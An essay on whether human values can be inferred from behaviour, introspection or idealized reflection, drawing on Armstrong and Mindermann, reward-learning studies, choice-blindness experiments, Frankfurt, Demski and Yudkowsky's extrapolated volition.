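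They also conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that sensible explanations are longer than the absurd ones. A sensible explanation has to specify how large each of a person's biases is, such as how far an arbitrary number shifts the price she would pay for chocolate compared with wine. It also has to settle which of her actions are mistakes, and people disagree about that. The conjecture could be false, because the shortest program for a person's behaviour may work by running something like her real planner on her real reward function. (Whether that would be evidence that the values are real is a separate question.) Even then, simplicity wouldn't distinguish her values from their opposites, because the trick with the minus signs works on every explanation.

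Scientists often accept ties like this. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour either theory, but this hardly matters because both make the same predictions. A tie between theories of what someone values has practical consequences, because an assistant that thinks the man secretly wants tea will take away his coffee.

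A reader of that post gave a more realistic example. Someone who drinks coffee every morning may want it, or she may wish she could stop but need it to wake up. She also doesn't take heroin, although if she tried it she might well behave as if she wanted more. Everything she does can fit an account of human irrationality in which drinking coffee is the mistake, or one in which avoiding heroin is.

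### A button that coerces or releases

It can be just as hard to tell whether someone has interfered with a person's values. Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent called H whose entire program is to keep pressing button 0 until an outsider presses a separate button, X, and then to keep pressing button 1 until the outsider presses X again, which switches H back to button 0.

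H may value pressing button 0, in which case X is like coercive brain surgery. H may instead have valued button 1 all along, in which case X frees it from tiresome social obligations. Or H may always do what it wants, and X changes which button gives it pleasure. If H were a person, someone who accepted the first account should not press X, while someone who accepted the second should press it at once.

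One reader objected that a pen also changes what it does when somebody clicks its button, and nobody asks about a pen's values. The objection seems right about H, which doesn't predict or compare anything. Armstrong answered that people's unexamined values often do behave like H, because many considerations sway people and it isn't clear which ones are relevant to their values. The nurse's year as a manager might have worn down a real ambition, freed her from one she had taken from other people, or given her new tastes. Unlike H, she also imagines futures and compares them, so there is more to examine in her case than a switch.

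Armstrong and Mindermann say an action overrides someone's values if it puts her in a situation where she acts in a way that scores badly by her own reward function. This definition can distinguish a manipulative advertisement from an informative one, but only for someone who already knows the reward function. For example, pressing X overrides H's values if H values button 0, but leaving X alone overrides them if H values button 1.

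### Does everyone maximise utility?

Explaining a person's behaviour by assuming they never make mistakes is an extreme form of an old idea in economics. Murray Rothbard argued in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956) that a person's actual choices demonstrate his preferences, so we can deduce from his actions that he was satisfying the desires he valued most. The common objection is that if any behaviour counts as maximising utility, we learn nothing about anyone from the claim that everyone maximises utility.

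The philosopher Adrian Piper develops this objection at length in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* (2013), arguing that the claim is either empty or inconsistent if it covers all human action. To show how it becomes empty, Piper describes Reginald, a mole assigned to stop a local government office from working. He buries his staff in useless forms, which is inefficient if his aim is to run the office but efficient if his aim is to sabotage it. If he were bad at sabotage too, a determined theorist could look for some further aim that his incompetence served. If acting on purpose is enough to count as acting efficiently, nobody can fail to be efficient. Piper quotes the economist D. M. Winch, who accepted that the principle was a truism and wrote that it is "completely general and cannot be false".

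Defenders might try to give the claim some content by treating utility maximisation as an aim that people really have. But then people could weigh it against their other aims, such as honesty, and give it up if it required too much sacrifice. According to Piper, this contradicts the claim that everyone always has it. Appealing to unconscious desires doesn't help either. A defender might say that a self-destructive drinker fails to maximise utility because her hidden desires defeat her conscious ones. But Piper points out that her drinking then achieves what she unconsciously wants, so she is still maximising utility.

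Piper doesn't object to using the theory for limited purposes, such as investments, insurance and lottery tickets. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms forbid some patterns of choice, but only once someone has decided which outcomes count as the same. The woman's circular choices among three cities are no longer circular if "New York instead of San Francisco" and "New York instead of Los Angeles" are different outcomes. An interpreter can also remove the circle by supposing that her tastes changed between choices. Piper argues that such charitable readings can preserve transitivity but make it empty. They don't have to make it empty, though, because Regenwetter and colleagues' model also allowed rankings to change, and experiments could have refuted it.

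The emptiness objection and the planner theorem therefore both imply that we need to decide in advance what would count as a mistake. Anyone who learns values from choices makes such a decision, and getting it wrong can cause harm.

### What people report when they choose

Christiano and colleagues assumed that someone comparing two video clips adds up the rewards in each and tends to pick the clip with the larger total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead compare the clips' regret, which is how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones available. In one of their examples, one clip ends with a car speeding towards a brick wall, and another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the larger total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but the second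 has the lower regret.

Knox and colleagues proved that if people compare clips by regret and make every possible comparison infinitely many times, their answers determine which behaviour is best. If people compare clips by total reward instead, their answers may not determine this. Suppose the choice is between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. But someone who always picks the larger total will rank winning first, the safe option second and losing last, whether the prize is 9 or 11. Her answers give the order of the outcomes but not how far apart they are, which is why von Neumann and Morgenstern had to ask about gambles.

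Even adding a constant to a reward function can reverse an agent's goal. If an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its destination, it should hurry. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, it gains 1 point each time and should never arrive. Comparing the total rewards of clips of equal length can't distinguish these two reward functions, because the constant raises each total by the same amount.

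Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people to test which model fits real answers better. Participants watched clips of a delivery van that earned money for reaching its destination and lost money for hitting a sheep. The regret model fit their answers modestly better. If we convert the reported results into probabilities, it gave about a 57% chance to the answer a person chose, compared with 54% for the model based on totals and 50% for guessing. The regret model also produced good driving more often when there was little data, though both models did well with plenty of data.

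Knox and colleagues could run this test because they had chosen the rewards and taught them to the participants. They also removed people who seemed not to understand the task, including anyone who preferred hitting a sheep.

Another common error is to mistake something a person wants as a means for something they want as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste, her AI assistant should cook more vegetables. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream. Marklund and colleagues show that if people choose between single steps by considering everything they expect to follow, a standard learning algorithm will mistake all of that expected value for immediate reward, even with unlimited data.

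They use a model with three states to show how badly this can turn out. Waiting is worth 0, an unpleasant intermediate step is worth −1, and a prize is worth a large amount. Each turn the agent waits, it has a small chance of reaching the intermediate step. It can then stay there as long as it likes, or collect the prize and go back to waiting.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the chance of moving on is 1% per turn. An agent that always goes for the prize earns about 0.97 per turn on average. If the learned reward function wrongly gives the intermediate step a reward of 5, then under that function staying at the step earns 5 per turn, while going for the prize earns about 1.03. The agent will therefore stay at the step forever, which is worth −1 per turn by the person's real values, the worst possible result.

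Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of means with ends has this effect in their model, provided the prize is large enough and the wait long enough. They don't have a general theorem for realistic settings. Their best practical example is a program that learned to play Montezuma's Revenge from human feedback. It had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

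### Assumptions that could narrow the choice

We could rule out the perverse explanation of the coffee drinker by assuming that people are roughly rational. The Bradley-Terry model does this by treating mistakes as random. But many human mistakes are systematic, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a learner that treats errors as random will misinterpret a mistake that someone keeps repeating. If a man relapses every evening, it will infer that he values drinking. Owain Evans and colleagues have built models that infer a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. This should help when the model includes the right bias.

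Suppose at least 95 of the coffee drinker's last 100 choices matched his values. That rules out the explanation that he wanted tea every time, but not which choices, if any, were mistakes. The mistakes might be the five cups he drank late at night, or the five evenings when he resisted a cup. Assuming that people are roughly rational rules out absurd explanations more easily than it decides between plausible ones.

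We could give more weight to the choices people settle on with practice. A reader of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* imagined a small child who is repeatedly offered a choice between a cupcake and a cricket, and by the fiftieth time reliably takes the cupcake. The idea resembles Plott's view that people discover their preferences through experience. This approach works well in the cupcake example, but people can also settle on heroin, so it needs some way to distinguish learning from addiction.

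De Font-Reaulx argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that our values have a rational structure, so a learner can infer some of them from others as well as from behaviour. For example, if Alice values her health and believes vegetables are good for her, that explains why she would choose them even if she hates the taste. But a learner must already know some of a person's values to infer others this way, and it has to learn those by other means.

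Evidence from the brain could reveal more about someone's values than behaviour does, because two people with the same policy may reach their decisions in different ways. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a different Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat, but Bob has been betting as though he has those cards. She calls, perhaps because she wants his money and infers from the odds that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he will. Her values and her beliefs about who will win are both opposite in the two cases, so she calls in both.

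If we could see how Alice decides, we might find a calculation based on the cards, followed by the rule "call if I'll probably win". That would be good evidence that she wants the money. In practice, we could also watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, though we would still be assuming that she isn't perverse. Looking inside her brain is difficult because a neuroscientist would first have to establish that a pattern of activity represents the chance of winning and not the chance of losing.

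Labels wouldn't always settle the matter either. A chess program might protect its bishops too carefully and have a readable formula that gives bishops a high score. Armstrong asks whether this program wants to keep its bishops, or wants to win and has a badly chosen formula. To answer, we would need to know what the score is for, which the programmer could presumably tell us. People had no programmer, and the nearest equivalent is evolution.

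Evolutionary history might explain some apparent mistakes as good shortcuts for a limited brain in an ancestral environment, and so tell us something about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely hard, and object that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false. The objection is strong if we take reproduction to be what people really want, but weaker if we use evolution only to learn how the brain makes decisions. Even so, knowing why people crave sugar doesn't settle whether the craving is one of their values or an obstacle to them.

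In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the philosopher David Lewis tackled a broader version of the problem. He asked how we could use all the physical facts about a man called Karl to work out what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis proposed several constraints on a good interpretation. One is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him reasons for what he does. Another, a principle of charity, is that they should be reasonable for someone with his history. The perverse explanation of the coffee drinker violates the first of these, since wanting tea is no reason to order coffee.

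Interpreting behaviour charitably requires a standard of what is reasonable, and people don't fully agree on one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Joan Miller's finding that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Two charitable interpreters might both reject the perverse explanation and still disagree about whether a late-night coffee is a pleasure or a weakness.

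But people do agree about many cases, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that humans must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a small set of them, together with enough data, would let a learner infer the rest. That hope seems reasonable for everyday cases like coffee and tea, but less so where people's own standards conflict.

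### Hidden values or no fact of the matter

Armstrong opens *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* by claiming that humans have no values unless we make strong assumptions about their rationality. The paper's theorem supports a weaker claim, that we can't infer their values from behaviour without such assumptions. Behaviour can underdetermine a person's values even if that person has a definite preference between coffee and tea.

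To conclude that a person's values are indeterminate, we would also have to assume that they are nothing more than his behaviour. Then "he wants coffee" and "he wants tea and always thwarts himself" would be equally correct descriptions of the same man, which hardly anyone believes. More plausibly, his values depend partly on something besides behaviour, such as how he reaches his decisions, and the theorem doesn't cover evidence of that kind.

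Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". The comparison fits only part of the problem. Whether the man wants coffee is a question about what he is like, even though nobody can answer it from a list of his actions. Hume's point applies more directly to the judgement that a late-night coffee was a mistake, if "mistake" means he ought to have done something else.

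Lewis was confident that complete information about Karl would leave no serious indeterminacy. He wrote that if someone proved that two conflicting interpretations both satisfied all his constraints perfectly, he would conclude that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. He called this a credo and offered no proof. The planner theorem doesn't refute him, because its absurd explanations violate constraints he had already proposed. A better counterexample would be two sensible accounts of the coffee drinker that fit his behaviour, brain and history equally well but differ on whether he wants the coffee.

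## Can introspection settle what someone values?

The man who always orders coffee seems able to tell whether he wants it by asking himself, without a record of his behaviour. If people had reliable access to their own values, introspection could distinguish someone who wants coffee from someone who wants tea but always acts against that desire. But psychologists have found that people are often wrong about why they chose something, and some philosophers argue that asking yourself what you want can change the answer.

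### Giving the wrong reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment disguised as a consumer survey. The researchers asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked whether it could have had an effect, virtually all of them said no.

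Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people can't observe what causes their judgements, so they name whatever cause seems plausible. In another of their experiments, 152 students read a scene from a John Updike novel in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the reported emotional impact, yet 86% of those who had read the passage said it had increased the impact. Students who saw the passage only afterwards predicted that it would have had much the same effect. The readers' reports about themselves were therefore no better than guesses by students who hadn't read the passage as part of the scene.

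Nisbett and Wilson admitted looking for situations where people would be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were just as bad as the participants'. Critics who reanalysed a related experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows concluded that its participants did have some access to the causes of their judgements. The shoppers knew which pair they thought was best and were mistaken only about why. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people usually know more about their own evaluations and plans than observers do.

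People can also be wrong about what they used to think. Nisbett and Wilson discuss a 1970 experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, in which people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had freely chosen to write moved towards the view they had defended. When the researchers asked them what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. The nurse who says she never really wanted to be a manager could be making this mistake. She may have wanted the job for eight years, stopped wanting it, and forgotten that she changed her mind.

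Or perhaps she preferred the bedside all along and kept herself from noticing. Wilson and Dunn write in *Self-Knowledge* that psychologists still dispute whether people can successfully repress unwanted thoughts. They think a more common obstacle to self-knowledge is that much of the mind, including some attitudes, is inaccessible to consciousness. If so, she could have been wrong about her ambition without hiding anything from herself.

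### Defending a choice they didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested whether people would notice that they were explaining a choice they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. On three of these occasions, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

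People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% counting those they said afterwards they had noticed. They noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces were less alike. Their reasons for choices they hadn't made were about as detailed, confident and emotional as their reasons for real ones. Some people praised features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

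The same group later tried the trick with jam and tea, and people noticed no more than a third of the swaps. Even with flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* extended the method to investments and pensions.

Accepting a swapped choice can also affect what people prefer afterwards. In a 2014 study, the group had people choose between the same faces again, and those who had accepted a face they originally rejected became more likely to choose it. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues reported in 2018 that secretly altering people's answers to political questions shifted their attitudes towards the false answers, and that some of the shift lasted a week.

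The participants may still have had a preference at the start. Someone who looks at two faces for a few seconds may like one slightly more and then forget which it was. A few participants gave reasons that fit only their original choice, such as liking a woman's smile while holding a picture of a different woman who looked solemn. But the later experiments suggest that defending a choice can help create the preference that supposedly led to it. If the nurse's friends often asked her why she wanted to be a manager, her answers may have made her want it more.

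### Wanting to want something

Even when someone correctly identifies a desire, he may say that it isn't what he really wants. Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), explains this using higher-order preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or to act on. He describes an addict who wants both to take a drug and to refrain, and who wants to act on the desire to refrain. If he takes the drug anyway, he can say that a force other than his own moved him. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who may have the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. On this account, the desires people want to act on determine what they really want.

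This could help us interpret the habit of the woman who drinks coffee every morning. The habit is a weakness if she wishes the desire for coffee didn't move her, but she wants the coffee if she is happy to act on that desire.

Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a higher-order desire is still only a desire. It adds another desire to the addict's conflict but doesn't explain why that one should prevail. The addict might also wish he cared less about being sober, because he thinks he worries too much about his family's opinion. If this wish can overrule his desire to be sober, some still higher desire could overrule the wish, and the series has no obvious end.

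Watson proposed that a person's real commitments are her values, her judgements about what is worth doing, rather than her desires at any level. An exasperated mother might have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child without seeing anything good in doing so. His view explains why the urge has no authority, but people can be estranged from their value judgements too. Someone whose father despised idleness may judge that she ought to be working while suspecting that this is his opinion rather than her own.

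Frankfurt replied in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987) that the series can end at a point that isn't arbitrary. Someone who adds up a column of figures may check the total once or twice and then stop, because she is confident that checking again would give the same answer. Similarly, a person can commit wholeheartedly to a desire when no conflict or doubt gives him a reason to keep asking. Frankfurt later described this as being satisfied with one's desires, meaning that one has no inclination to change them. Satisfaction isn't another desire, so it doesn't need a higher desire to support it.

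This stops the regress, but not necessarily at what the person values. He may have no inclination to change because he is depressed or exhausted, or has never imagined an alternative. The comparison with arithmetic also overlooks that a column of figures has a correct total whether or not anyone checks it, so a person can be confident about the total and wrong. If wholeheartedness is what makes a desire truly someone's own, there is no independent answer for him to be right or wrong about.

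The nurse might have been wholehearted about management for eight years and about bedside nursing afterwards. Frankfurt's account would then imply that she really wanted each in turn, and that she is wrong to say she never wanted to be a manager. If she was torn the whole time, his account wouldn't settle which she really wanted.

In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Noggle (1999) locates the authority of desires at the centre of a person's psychology rather than at the top of a hierarchy. He pictures beliefs, desires and other attitudes as a web in which some concerns are more central than others. Satisfying a desire matters to someone in the right way only if the desire reflects or responds to her deepest concerns, which she couldn't lose without becoming a very different person psychologically. Noggle imagines turning into a monk or a neo-Nazi, and says that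 either change would destroy the concerns that make him who he is.

A web has no top level, so it avoids the regress. But if the central concerns get their authority from how they fit together, they have to support one another, which is circular. A different set of concerns, such as the neo-Nazi's, might fit together equally well.

### Asking what is worth wanting

People encounter a different kind of circle when they ask themselves what they want. Gareth Evans observed that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same facts about the world as you would if they asked whether there will be one. You don't search your mind for a belief. Richard Moran argued in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that people can often answer questions about their other attitudes, including many of their desires, in the same way.

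Before her promotion, the nurse could have answered "Do I want to be a manager?" by thinking about the pay, the chance to fix the rosters and the time she would lose with patients. Philosophers call this transparency, because she would be answering a question about her own mind by asking whether the job was worth wanting.

If someone asks herself whether she wants a job and concludes that it is worth wanting, she will normally want it partly because of that conclusion. Her answer is then more like a decision than a measurement. This would explain why she can speak about her ambitions with an authority that even a well-informed friend lacks, since the friend can predict her decision but can't make it for her.

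Transparency may also explain some of the choice-blindness results. When asked why he chose a face, a participant may look at the photograph in his hand and think about what is attractive in it. He then gives a false account of how he chose, even if he reasonably describes what is attractive in the photograph.

The idea doesn't apply to every desire. People don't find out whether they are thirsty by considering the merits of water, and a smoker can decide that cigarettes aren't worth wanting and still crave one. Moran accepts this and limits his claim to desires that depend on a person's reasons. The smoker has to learn about his craving as an observer would, by noticing that it persists.

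The circularity is also harder to avoid with desire than with belief. How much the nurse wants a job may affect whether it is worth wanting, because people often get more satisfaction from things they wanted, whereas her beliefs about whether a war is coming don't normally affect whether it comes.

### When satisfaction depends on desire

Kusser and Spohn (1992), in *The Utility of Pleasure is a Pain for Decision Theory*, argue that this dependence breaks the usual way of calculating expected utilities, which works only if the probabilities of the possible results don't depend on the utility being calculated.

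Kusser and Spohn describe a woman who was miserable to be pregnant two years ago, when she didn't want a baby, and is happy to be pregnant now that she does. They also argue that nobody can choose a profession simply by working out how satisfying each one would be, because that isn't definite until the person has at least a rough idea of how much she wants each profession. They trace the argument to Joseph Butler, who used a similar point in the eighteenth century against the view that people pursue only their own happiness.

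Suppose the nurse cares about becoming a manager only for the satisfaction it would bring, which is worth 10 if she gets it and 0 if she doesn't. Let x be the utility she gives the job, and p(x) the chance that it would satisfy her if she wanted it that much. Her utility for the job should then match the satisfaction she expects from it:

x = 10 × p(x)

Kusser and Spohn's full equation also allows the job to have value for its own sake. In either version, x appears on both sides, so she can't calculate it in the usual way and can only look for a value of x that makes the two sides equal.

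More than one value of x may work. If her chance of satisfaction is 20% when x is below 5 and 80% when it is 5 or more, both 2 and 8 work, because she should expect little from the job if she wants it only a little and a lot if she wants it a lot. But if wanting the job too much would spoil it, her chance might be 80% when x is below 5 and 20% otherwise, and then no value works. Any utility below 5 would be too low, because she should expect 8, and any utility of 5 or more would be too high, because she should expect 2.

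Kusser and Spohn use the equation to define true desires. A person's true desires are those that match the satisfaction they would bring, given true beliefs about what would satisfy her. If several levels of desire meet this condition, the highest is the true one. In the example with two solutions, the nurse's true utility for the job would be 8, even if she now gives it a 2 and is consistent in doing so.

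This gives "true desire" a precise meaning, but choosing the highest solution assumes that expected satisfaction should break the tie. Kusser and Spohn point out that people can also restore the match by learning to enjoy what they already want, and that this needn't be irrational. The value the nurse puts on different kinds of satisfaction may therefore change too, and then the equation would have no fixed starting point.

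Kusser and Spohn doubt that anyone could use the equation to make decisions. Most people don't know how satisfying it would be to be a free climber, let alone how satisfying it would be if they really wanted to be one, and people can't simply choose to have a desire. Kusser and Spohn think the equation works better as a model of learning. When someone stops getting a thrill from rock and roll, her desires no longer match her satisfactions and something has to change, but the equation doesn't specify what. The nurse's unhappy year as a manager could have been evidence of a mismatch like this.

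### Where reflection leads

There can be a single definite answer to what someone values even when she judges her values by those same values. A fixed point of reflection is a set of values that a person would endorse if she used it to judge itself. She may have one, several or none, depending on how her judgements change as her values change.

Suppose a woman gives her family a weight of x when it conflicts with her career, where 0 means that her career always comes first and 1 means that her family does. Let f(x) be the weight she endorses when she reflects with a current weight of x. She then adopts that weight and reflects again. Nobody has measured a function like this, so the three below are only illustrations:

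| Weight she endorses | Starting at 0.2 | Starting at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) = 0.3 + 0.5x | 0.4, 0.5, 0.55, and on towards 0.6 | 0.7, 0.65, 0.625, and on towards 0.6 |
| f(x) = x²(3 − 2x) | 0.104, 0.030, 0.003, and on towards 0 | 0.896, 0.970, 0.997, and on towards 1 |
| f(x) = 1 − x | 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, and so on forever | 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, and so on forever |

If f(x) = 0.3 + 0.5x, each round of reflection halves her distance from 0.6, so she approaches 0.6 from any starting point. Her reasoning is circular, because she always uses her current weight to judge what the weight should be, but it has only one stable result.

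If f(x) = x²(3 − 2x), reflection strengthens whichever side she already favours. She ends up at 0 if she starts below 0.5 and at 1 if she starts above it. If she starts at exactly 0.5, she stays there, but the slightest change would send her towards 0 or 1. Her starting point determines where she ends up, but two women who start at 0.49 and 0.51 will end up with opposite values, and a difference that small could come from the wording of a question.

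If f(x) = 1 − x, she thinks she has gone too far whichever she favours. When she puts her career first, she endorses putting her family first, and once she does that, she endorses putting her career first again. The only weight she would endorse while holding it is 0.5, but if she adopts each weight she endorses, she never reaches 0.5 unless she starts there. If she moved only halfway towards the weight she endorsed, she would reach it in one step. The result therefore depends on how she revises her values as well as on what she endorses.

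A fixed point must exist if f is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps. Since f(0) can't be less than 0 and f(1) can't be more than 1, the graph starts on or above the line y = x and ends on or below it, so it must meet the line somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to several weights at once, as long as the possible weights form a closed, bounded set with no holes or dents. If f jumps, there may be no fixed point. For example, a woman who endorses a weight of 1 whenever her weight is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise, never endorses the weight she has.

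Continuity doesn't guarantee that there is only one fixed point. Banach's fixed-point theorem gives a condition that does. There must be some number c less than 1 such that, for any two weights x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ c|x − y|

If reflection always brings two different starting points closer together by at least a certain proportion, there is exactly one fixed point, and repeated reflection approaches it from any starting point. The function 0.3 + 0.5x meets this condition because it halves the distance between any two points. A function can also have exactly one fixed point without meeting the condition, as 1 − x does.

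So circularity alone doesn't make a person's values indeterminate. But she would struggle to discover by introspection which kind of function she has, because she would need to know what she would endorse if she held different values. Even if there is only one fixed point, it may differ from what she values now. If she gives her family a weight of 0.2 today and would move to 0.6 on reflection, we still need a reason to call 0.6 her true weight and 0.2 a mistake. A fanatic might also endorse his own values completely, which would make them a fixed point without showing that he was right to endorse them.

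### Reflection without a final judge

Keith Lehrer has argued that a person's higher-order evaluations can converge, so that adding another level of evaluation eventually makes no difference. Repeated averaging, which he and Carl Wagner used to model agreement between people, shows how this could work within one person. Suppose a surgeon gives her family a weight of 0.9 when she thinks as a parent and 0.3 when she thinks as a surgeon. As a parent, she trusts her parental judgement 80% and her professional judgement 20%. As a surgeon, she trusts her parental judgement 40% and her professional judgement 60%.

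Averaging by these proportions changes the two weights from 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.78 and 0.54, and then to about 0.73 and 0.64. If she keeps going, both approach 0.7. The disagreement shrinks at every step, so she doesn't need a highest level to settle the matter. But the answer depends on where she started and how much she trusted each judgement, and one can ask whether she would endorse that trust. If she put no trust in her professional judgement as a parent, and none in her parental judgement as a surgeon, the two weights would never change.

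Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed something similar for machines, which he calls learning normativity. His main example is language. Children learn to speak correctly from people who make mistakes, and nobody can write down all the rules. Adults can correct a child's sentence, but the corrections may be wrong, and so may people's ideas about what makes a good correction. Demski wants a system that can learn from feedback at every level, including feedback on how it interprets feedback, without treating any of it as final. Nobody could teach infinitely many levels separately, so what the system learns at one level has to carry over to the others.

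The nurse might tell such a system that she wants to be a manager. Later, she might tell it not to rely on what she says about jobs she hasn't tried, and then complain that it has become too quick to dismiss her ambitions. The system would use each comment to reinterpret the others, rather than taking the most recent or most abstract one as her true view.

Demski also tried to describe this mathematically. He looked for another kind of fixed point, a collection of ways of judging that would reproduce itself when the system used it to choose the next collection. He acknowledged that there would be many of these, some of them crazy, and that the starting collection would affect which one the system reached. His design also used a permanent rule for turning feedback into changes, so it didn't fully achieve his aim of leaving every level open to correction. One critic doubted that people could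 give good feedback at high levels, because they often overlook things in the abstract that would be obvious in a particular case.

A reader of Demski's proposal wondered whether language is hard to capture in rules partly because it keeps changing. Demski thought the difficulty would remain if usage stopped changing today. But he agreed that if people kept applying their opinions about good usage, the language would change, even if they thought they were only correcting mistakes. Similarly, when the nurse thinks about her ambition and gives it up, she may be correcting a mistake about what she values or changing what she values.

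## Would a better-informed self give a single answer?

The nurse wants to be a ward manager, but she knows only part of what the job involves and little about how it would affect her. Many philosophers have proposed judging what is good for her by what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and thought clearly about them. This idealization replaces a person's actual attitudes with those she would have under better conditions. If every way of informing her led to the same ranking of possible lives, that ranking would be a good candidate for her true utility function, and her present wishes would be rough estimates of it.

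The proposal fits how people treat their own mistakes. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, describes no longer wanting to drink from a glass after learning that it holds poison, and no longer wanting to see a man hanged after learning that he is the defence attorney and not the accused. Both changes seem like improvements. Information can also create desires. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it, so eating some would be good for him.

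### What the informed self has to do

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed testing desires through what he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person pictures the relevant facts vividly and repeatedly, without anyone praising or shaming her into an answer, and her desire is rational if it survives. Brandt counted only facts available from the science of her day and public evidence. The nurse's wish to be a manager would fail his test if it would fade once she dwelt on how little time managers spend with patients.

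But a fully informed person doesn't need everything an ignorant one needs. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but her informed self would already know the time and have no desire to check. Peter Railton's version, published in 1986, therefore asks what the informed self would want her actual self to want. The informed self becomes an adviser who knows everything about the actual self's situation and makes no errors of reasoning.

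David Lewis, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), put more weight on imagination. He held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible, and that valuing something means wanting to want it. As Sobel points out, this doesn't require knowing every fact. The nurse would have to imagine a manager's working day accurately, but she wouldn't need to know what is in the hospital's accounts.

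In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2004) extended the idea to humanity. He wanted the first superintelligent machine to work out what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act on those wishes where they converged. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the essay obsolete almost immediately but kept its central idea. In the later version on Arbital, the machine acts only to the extent that most people, once extrapolated, would predictably want the same things.

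Brandt, Railton and Lewis offered theories of what it is for something to be good or valuable. Yudkowsky needed a method that a machine could use to find out what is good or valuable, and a method can be useful even if it sometimes gives no answer or a slightly wrong one. crazy88 and a co-author drew this distinction in a 2012 essay on the forum LessWrong, and argued that some objections to the philosophers' theories count less against Yudkowsky's method.

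In a comment on that essay, Yudkowsky illustrated the basic step with a machine that predicts a man will drink from a glass of bleach because he thinks it is water. In its model of how the man decides, the machine replaces his world-model (his internal picture of what exists and how it works) with its own more accurate one, then runs the model again. This time the modelled man asks for water. The step works only if the machine can separate what the man wants from what he believes, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't supply that separation. Yudkowsky acknowledged that people are messier than this, and that getting a coherent utility function out of an accurate model of a person isn't as simple as supposing infinite knowledge.

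### Comparing every life from one point of view

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind these theories as a bird's-eye view that takes in what each of a person's possible lives would be like from the inside. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, had called the approach unworkable. Their main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To rank a person's possible lives, her informed self must know what each would be like for her.
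2. She can know what some lives are like only by living them.
3. Living some of them would leave her unable to experience others as she otherwise would have.
4. So no single self can know everything that the ranking requires.

Sobel's example is a first kiss. If an adviser sampled all of a person's possible first kisses, one after another, only the first would be a first kiss. The nurse's adviser has a similar problem when she takes on different characters. After twenty years as a brisk administrator, the adviser might no longer be able to feel what a quiet hour with a patient means to someone who never left the ward.

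Sobel considered letting the adviser live each life, forget it, live the next one fresh, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a very different point of view may be unlike living it, and suddenly remembering hundreds of lives might drive her mad. Even if she stayed sane, she might see the ordinary person she was advising much as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that this person would be better off dead. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, Sobel adds that the limitations these theories remove help shape how people value things.

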